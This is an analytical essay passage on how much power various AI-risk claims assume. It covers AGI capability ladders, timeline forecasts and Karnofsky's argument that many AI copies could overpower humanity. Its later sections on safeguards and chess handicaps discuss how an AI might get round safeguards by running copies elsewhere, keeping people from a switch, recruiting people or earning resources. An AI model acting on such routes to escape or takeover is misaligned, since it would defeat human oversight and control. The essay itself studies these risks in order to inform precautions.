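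Observers can make deception harder by using seismographs, satellites and sealed cameras, and having people in different countries compare the records. The visitor would then have to alter all the records consistently. But someone still has to look at each record and remember what it showed. Even arithmetic is open to doubt, because checking a sum means remembering the previous line. Descartes worried that God might make him go wrong every time he added two and three.

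In the worked example, a deceiver is a rival who seems to pass every test. If the observer starts by thinking a deceiver is as likely as an omnipotent being, no series of successes will make omnipotence more likely than deception.

This kind of doubt need not extend to everyday observations. Somebody might be tampering with our brains when we read a thermometer, but we rightly ignore the possibility, partly because we know of nobody who could do it. That reason no longer holds once the visitor has demonstrated fine control over living tissue, and each further medical miracle is also evidence that the visitor could deceive us.

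A visitor's claim to be omnipotent would not settle the matter. In a Scientific American column, Shermer describes a *Star Trek* film in which a malicious alien impersonates God for personal gain. Captain Kirk becomes suspicious when the supposed god asks for his starship, which an omnipotent being would not need, but a more careful impostor would not have asked. An honest visitor could also be wrong about its own omnipotence, since never having failed does not prove that it cannot fail.

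Deception also weakens the one result that seemed decisive, a clear failure. An omnipotent being could pretend to fail test 11, and the observer would wrongly conclude that its power was limited. A failure refutes omnipotence only if the observer can be sure that the visitor was trying.

The observer can still set a lower bound on the power involved, though it may be much lower than it first seemed. If a million people remember the mountain in its old place and now see it in a new one, then something either moved the mountain or altered what they see or remember. Whatever did it had at least enough power for the easier of the two.

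## Claims about AI that depend on the level of power assumed

People who call a future AI system "superintelligent" often disagree about what it could do. The word means only that the system far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such a system might still be far from technological maturity, let alone omnipotence, so a claim about what it could do also needs an assumption about its power.

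### Ladders that measure AI against people

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" is a typical ladder. (AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, usually means a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks.) Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, set the levels by comparing a system with skilled adults:

| Level | Standard | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
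| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2: Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | The voice assistant Siri |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | The chess program Stockfish |

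A general system must meet the standard on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at level 1 overall, although it was competent at short essays and simple coding. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts the split between narrow and general systems with a scheme by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, which grades systems by the number and variety of tasks they master.

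Level 5 has no upper end, so it would include both a general system slightly better than the best human experts and one that had reached the limits of physics.

A system's level also depends on which people it is compared with. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard and scores systems from 0 to 100%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The choice can make a large difference. If 2% of adults can program, and an AI programs better than half of them, it is at the 50th percentile of adults with the skill, which makes it "competent", but at the 99th percentile of all adults, which would make it "exceptional".

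*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a "Kardashev-style" hierarchy for AI, based on test results instead of power. A system gets a separate score for each family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory or social interaction, and that score is its worst result on any set of tests in the family. To reach a level, it has to pass a threshold in every family, so a system that reasons very well but has a poor memory is limited by its memory score. Two systems can therefore share a level even though each can do things the other can't.

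The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines some of its milestones by what an AI company would give up. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If the company had a Superhuman AI Researcher, it would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

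In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues brought their forecasts forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. In August, the highest estimate any of them gave for a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 was 50%.

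Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has multiplied the pace by 1.7. The dates are uncertain, because METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. However, several simple extrapolations from other data also point to 2027 or 2028.

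The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

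The best agent now completes over 16 times as many of the projects, but this does not make it 16 times as capable, because the projects agents still fail may be much harder than the ones they complete. The result also depends on which tasks are tested. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

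None of these ladders has a physical unit, unlike Sharma's scale, which is measured in operations per second. A high rank on an AI ladder shows that a system can do at least what certain people can do. This sets a lower bound on the system's power, just as seeing a mountain moved gives an observer a lower bound on the power of whatever moved it.

### Five claims in order of the power they need

| Claim | Least power it needs |
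|---|---|
| AI could overpower humanity by numbers and speed | Human-level ability, many copies and enough computers |
| AI could win by methods nobody foresaw | Better knowledge or search than ours in at least one field that matters |
| AI could multiply industry quickly | Human-level ability, plus robots, materials and energy |
| AI could predict people and markets in detail | For long forecasts, more precision than physics may allow |
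| No safeguard could hold against AI | Taken literally, the power to make theorems false |

The order is only rough. Surprising people takes knowledge, and multiplying industry takes control of a lot of matter, so neither clearly needs more power than the other.

### Numbers and speed

Holden Karnofsky argued in a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that AI could overpower people without being cleverer than them. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky estimated that whoever built the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That many copies might defeat humanity if they worked together against us.

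The number of copies is the computing used for training divided by the computing needed to run one copy for a year. Using Sharma's middle estimate for a human brain, 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, one copy needs about 3 × 10²³ FLOP a year. Three hundred million copies would then need about 10³² FLOP. At best, all the computing suited to AI in 2024 would have needed nearly 300 years to do that much.

This shows how uncertain the number is, but it does not refute Karnofsky, because a human-level AI might need much less computing than a brain. Sharma estimates that the world's AI hardware was equivalent to very roughly a million brains in 2024 and will reach between ten and a hundred million by 2030. Even ten million is as large as the workforce of a medium-sized country.

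The copies could also think faster than we do. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) takes as its "bare baseline" for superintelligence a large number of AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert and running at 100 times human speed, so that they would do a century of thinking in a year. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think 10,000 times human speed is possible. They add that such minds would never need to sleep, and could copy themselves and trade experiences.

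Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a fairly small advantage in science and planning can be decisive, and give the Spanish conquistadors as an example. The conquistadors also had many local allies and brought diseases that killed a large part of the population, which weakens the example. But it still suggests that a small force can win if it recruits people to fight on its side, which an AI with money might also manage.

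The best reply is that the copies would need hardware, electricity and physical labour, and people control nearly all of these. Thinking faster also doesn't speed up a process that takes a fixed time. To a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours, a one-day experiment would seem to last about 27 years. The copies might also disagree, or one of them might reveal the plan.

These are good reasons to think AI would fail if it started with nothing. They become weaker as companies give AI systems more money, equipment and control over computers. Everything in this scenario is reachable, so the dispute is mainly about what goals the systems would have and how much people will have given them.

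### Methods nobody foresaw

Defenders can prepare only for the methods they can imagine, so an AI that is uncontainable in Yudkowsky's sense could beat them with a method they had missed. That method would not need to involve new physics.

Chess suggests that a much stronger player may still do mostly familiar things. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in less than a day, without seeing any human games, and then beat Stockfish, the leading chess program. It rediscovered openings people had played for centuries. Researchers who examined its neural network found that it worked out many of the same things as human players, such as which side had more material, along with many quantities the researchers could not interpret. Experts can usually see why one of its moves was worth considering, even if they would have chosen another.

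On this view, a superintelligence asked to increase the world's paperclip production would give advice a factory manager would recognise. It would buy good machines, choose cheap metals and build near a source of energy, and do all this better than we do.

Chess is played on 64 squares by rules that everybody knows, which limits the scope for surprises. Go has a larger board and far more possible games, and programs surprised professional players so much that the players changed how they play. If surprises become more common as the possibilities multiply, we should expect more of them in the real world, where nobody knows all the rules.

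Foreseeing the general method may not help much either. People who expect an AI to attack their computers through a software flaw still have to find the flaw before it does. The weaker form of the claim, that AI will find particular methods nobody foresaw, is therefore very plausible. There is much less evidence for the stronger form, that its methods will be of a kind nobody has thought of.

### How fast industry could grow

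*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages of growth after AI has automated thinking. In the first, AI directs human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and factories run by robots build more robots and factories. They think such an industry could double about once a year with present physical technology. In the third, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

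Growth at this rate would soon hit the heat limit. If energy use doubled every year along with industry, humanity would reach Sagan's Type 1.0 in about nine years, and using that much energy on the ground could warm the planet by about 6 °C. To avoid this, the robots would have to become much more efficient, stop multiplying or move into space, as SpaceX proposes to do with its data centres.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that advanced AI could transform society, but they expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. They reject the view, which they say many heads of AI companies hold, that superintelligence will simply remove these bottlenecks.

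*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier AI Snake Oil essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives more of the reasoning. Inventing a method, building useful products from it and getting people to adopt them happen on different timescales, and the essay predicts that the whole process will take decades. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged their buildings and their work, which took decades.

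The two sides disagree mainly about whether an industry run by AI would have to work through existing organisations. A hospital or a bank that adopts AI has to change its rules and retrain its staff. An automated factory that builds another one on empty land has much less to change, but somebody must still supply the land, the permits and the first generation of robots. If one government or company could supply them all, industry might double every year in one place while most of society changed slowly. Kapoor and colleagues have the better case for the next few years, because nobody yet has factories that can build more factories. After that, I think their argument depends on people choosing to keep the bottlenecks.

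### Predicting people and markets

Heninger and Johnson give two reasons why a superintelligence might do hardly better than people at some task. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that nobody could do it well. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible for anyone to predict well. If they are right, it will be harder for an AI to manipulate people, since it cannot reliably predict how they will respond.

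However, an AI may not need to predict anyone in detail. Suppose it guesses whether a share will rise or fall and is right 51% of the time. This is almost useless for a single trade, but in 10,000 independent trades it can expect 5,100 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 50, so it has about a 98% chance of being right more often than wrong. If the trades are of equal size and cost little, it will probably make money. Similarly, someone trying to win a close election needs to persuade only a few voters in every hundred, and does not need to know in advance which ones.

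Markets are harder to predict than this example suggests, because other traders react. Once rivals find the same pattern, their trades tend to remove the profit. Wolpert's theorem also implies that two independent traders cannot both be certain of predicting each other, however intelligent they are.

An AI could plausibly make money from markets and influence crowds. Predicting what one person will decide on a particular day next year is a much stronger power, and may be impossible for any observer who cannot intervene.

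### What safeguards rest on

A good argument supports the claim that no safeguard could hold against a superintelligence. Defenders have to close every gap, because an attacker needs to find only one. An attacker that knows more than the defenders will probably find gaps they missed.

This argument works against some safeguards much better than others. They differ in what would have to be false for them to fail:

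| What the safeguard rests on | Example | How an attacker might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem | Encrypting a message with a random key as long as the message, used only once | Steal the key, or persuade someone to reveal it |
| A physical law | Cutting off all power to a computer | Run a copy elsewhere, or keep people away from the switch |
| An unproved conjecture | A digital signature that is secure if a certain mathematical problem is hard | Find a fast method for the problem |
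| Nobody having found a way | A software barrier that testers failed to get through | Find the way |

The key in the first row shifts each letter of the message by a random amount. Three encrypted letters could stand for CAT, DOG or any other three letters, because each has a key that fits and every key is equally likely. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power would therefore learn nothing from the encrypted text except its length. So the claim that no safeguard could hold, read literally, is false for any attacker that cannot break the laws of logic.

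Digital signatures cannot have the same protection. A signature lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key, so anyone can also quickly check whether a forged signature would pass. If P equalled NP, there would be a fast way to find one that does. A proof that a signature scheme is secure against every fast attack would therefore also prove that P and NP differ. Proving that they differ, however, would not be enough to show that a particular scheme is secure.

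HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that could resist quantum computers. It relied on the assumption that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, and it survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that one researcher working with its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

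Halving the strength of a key does far more than halve the work of breaking it. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work. Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take the supercomputer El Capitan 6 trillion years at one step per operation. Halving the strength to 64 bits leaves 2⁶⁴ steps, which would take ten seconds. Real attacks need many operations per step, but the difference would still be enormous.

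HAWK's security officially rested on a conjecture, but much of the evidence for the conjecture was that experts had tried to break the scheme and failed. The last two rows of the table can therefore be hard to tell apart in practice. Two years of failure by human experts is useful evidence about what other human experts can do, but much weaker evidence about what an AI can do if it can try more ideas or combine them differently.

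The attack on HAWK did not show that all signature schemes will fail, because others rest on different problems, some of which have withstood decades of attack. Here AI helped the defenders by exposing a weakness before anyone had deployed the scheme. Larger keys might restore the lost strength, but they would make signatures slower.

The best safeguard against an attacker of unknown ability is one that rests on a theorem or a physical law. But such safeguards cover few of the things people want to protect, and they usually depend on somebody keeping a key secret or reaching a switch in time. So it is quite possible that a superintelligence could defeat every safeguard we are likely to use, even though it could not defeat every possible one.

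### Two opposite errors

A superintelligence could be dangerous without being omnipotent. Chess programs beat the best human players from an equal start, but they can still lose if they start with too few pieces. Some people treat a superintelligence as if it were omnipotent, which makes every story in which it wins seem equally believable and precautions seem pointless. Others correctly point out that it would not be omnipotent, but it does not follow that it would be harmless.

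AlphaZero's estimated rating is about 3,500 on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare strength, and a typical grandmaster's is about 2,500. If D is the difference between two ratings, the weaker player can expect this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

With a gap of 1,000, this comes to 0.3%, so the grandmaster has almost no chance in a normal game.

Now suppose AlphaZero starts without its queen. By one estimate, a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. If a queen is worth ten pawns, AlphaZero's effective rating falls by 2,000, to 1,500. The gap is again 1,000, but this time the grandmaster can expect 99.7% of the game points. Removing a rook, worth about five pawns, would make the players roughly equal.

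These figures are rough, because the number of points a pawn is worth varies with the level of play. AlphaZero also chooses its moves as if its opponent were as strong as itself, so a program that set traps for human players would probably do better than AlphaZero when playing without a queen. But there are some handicaps that no skill can overcome. For example, under the rules of chess, a player with only a king cannot checkmate anyone.

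Even with all its pieces, AlphaZero lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, but these losses are weak evidence of a human's chances because Stockfish is also superhuman. People who infer from such limits that AI is safe make the same mistake as a grandmaster who expects to beat AlphaZero in a normal game because it loses without its queen.

How dangerous an AI is depends partly on the resources and access it starts with. An AI on a single disconnected computer may be at a serious disadvantage, while one that already runs power stations, writes most of the world's software and advises governments has many more ways to affect the world.

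The comparison with chess also leaves out ways the position can change. A chess player can't buy another queen, but an AI might earn money, recruit people or copy itself, and so reduce its handicap. A handicap that is large enough today may therefore need to be larger later. People can also do things that a grandmaster cannot, such as changing the rules or getting help from other AI systems.

*AI as Normal Technology* calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". This may well be right if the usual idea is of a mind with unlimited power. But the criticism does not apply to Karnofsky's argument, which requires only a large number of systems about as capable as people.

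### Can an AI be both as capable and as good as possible?

Theists traditionally hold that God is all-powerful, all-knowing and all-good. Barta (2023), in *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence*, defines a "godlike" AI by the physical counterparts of these properties: it would be as powerful, as intelligent and as good as possible. Barta then argues that no such AI can exist. In outline:

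1. A godlike AI would have the best possible capability, intelligence and alignment (roughly, goodness).
2. If the best design for capability or intelligence is not also the best for alignment, no system can have the best of both.
3. If the same design is best for both, no gain in capability at that point costs any alignment.
4. Some gain in capability at that point does cost some alignment.
5. Therefore the best designs differ, and a godlike AI does not exist.

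The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument depends mainly on step 4. Barta begins with a principle engineers often use, that when a design is on the "Pareto frontier", improving one quality makes another worse. In Barta's wording, two qualities "cannot necessarily" both be at their best. This means that they *may* conflict, but step 4 is the claim that they *do*.

A machine could have one dial for capability and another for alignment, each numbered from 0 to 10. We could set both to 10 if the dials were independent, but not if their settings could add up to no more than 10. Barta's principle is true of both kinds of machine, so we cannot use it to determine which kind an AI would be.

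Barta offers two reasons to accept step 4. The first is that a single example of a conflict would establish it, whereas anyone who denies it has to rule out every possible conflict. The second is that most industrial designs involve trade-offs. This may be a reason to expect a conflict, but establishing step 4 still requires an example.

The other reason is a set of scenarios in which a conflict would arise. An AI might have to destroy itself to observe the last undiscovered particle, or it might discover that morality has no basis. More efficient technology might crowd out kindness, as an invasive species crowds out others. An AI might also become so powerful that it decides morality applies only to the weak. Barta argues that all of these scenarios deserve some credence because none can be strictly disproved.

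Giving some credence to each of the four scenarios does not prove that at least one is true. If each had an independent 5% chance of being true, the chance that at least one was true would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. That danger would be well worth worrying about, but there would still be an 81% chance that none of them was true.

Barta also compares a godlike AI to an engine, which can approach 100% efficiency but never reach it. The comparison shows that one quality can have a limit, not that two can conflict. It also suggests that falling short of the optimum may not matter much, since people use engines that are far from perfectly efficient.

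Even a sound version of the argument would rule out only an AI that was the best possible in every respect at once. A superintelligence only has to be far better than people, which is a much lower standard. An AI slightly below the maximum in capability might be perfectly aligned and still be far more capable than people.

Barta concludes that nobody should be allowed to try to build a superintelligence without an airtight proof that an aligned one is possible. There may be good reasons for such a rule, including the danger of a system whose goals conflict with ours. But a conflict at the limits of what is possible would be very weak evidence about the trade-offs in systems that people could build.
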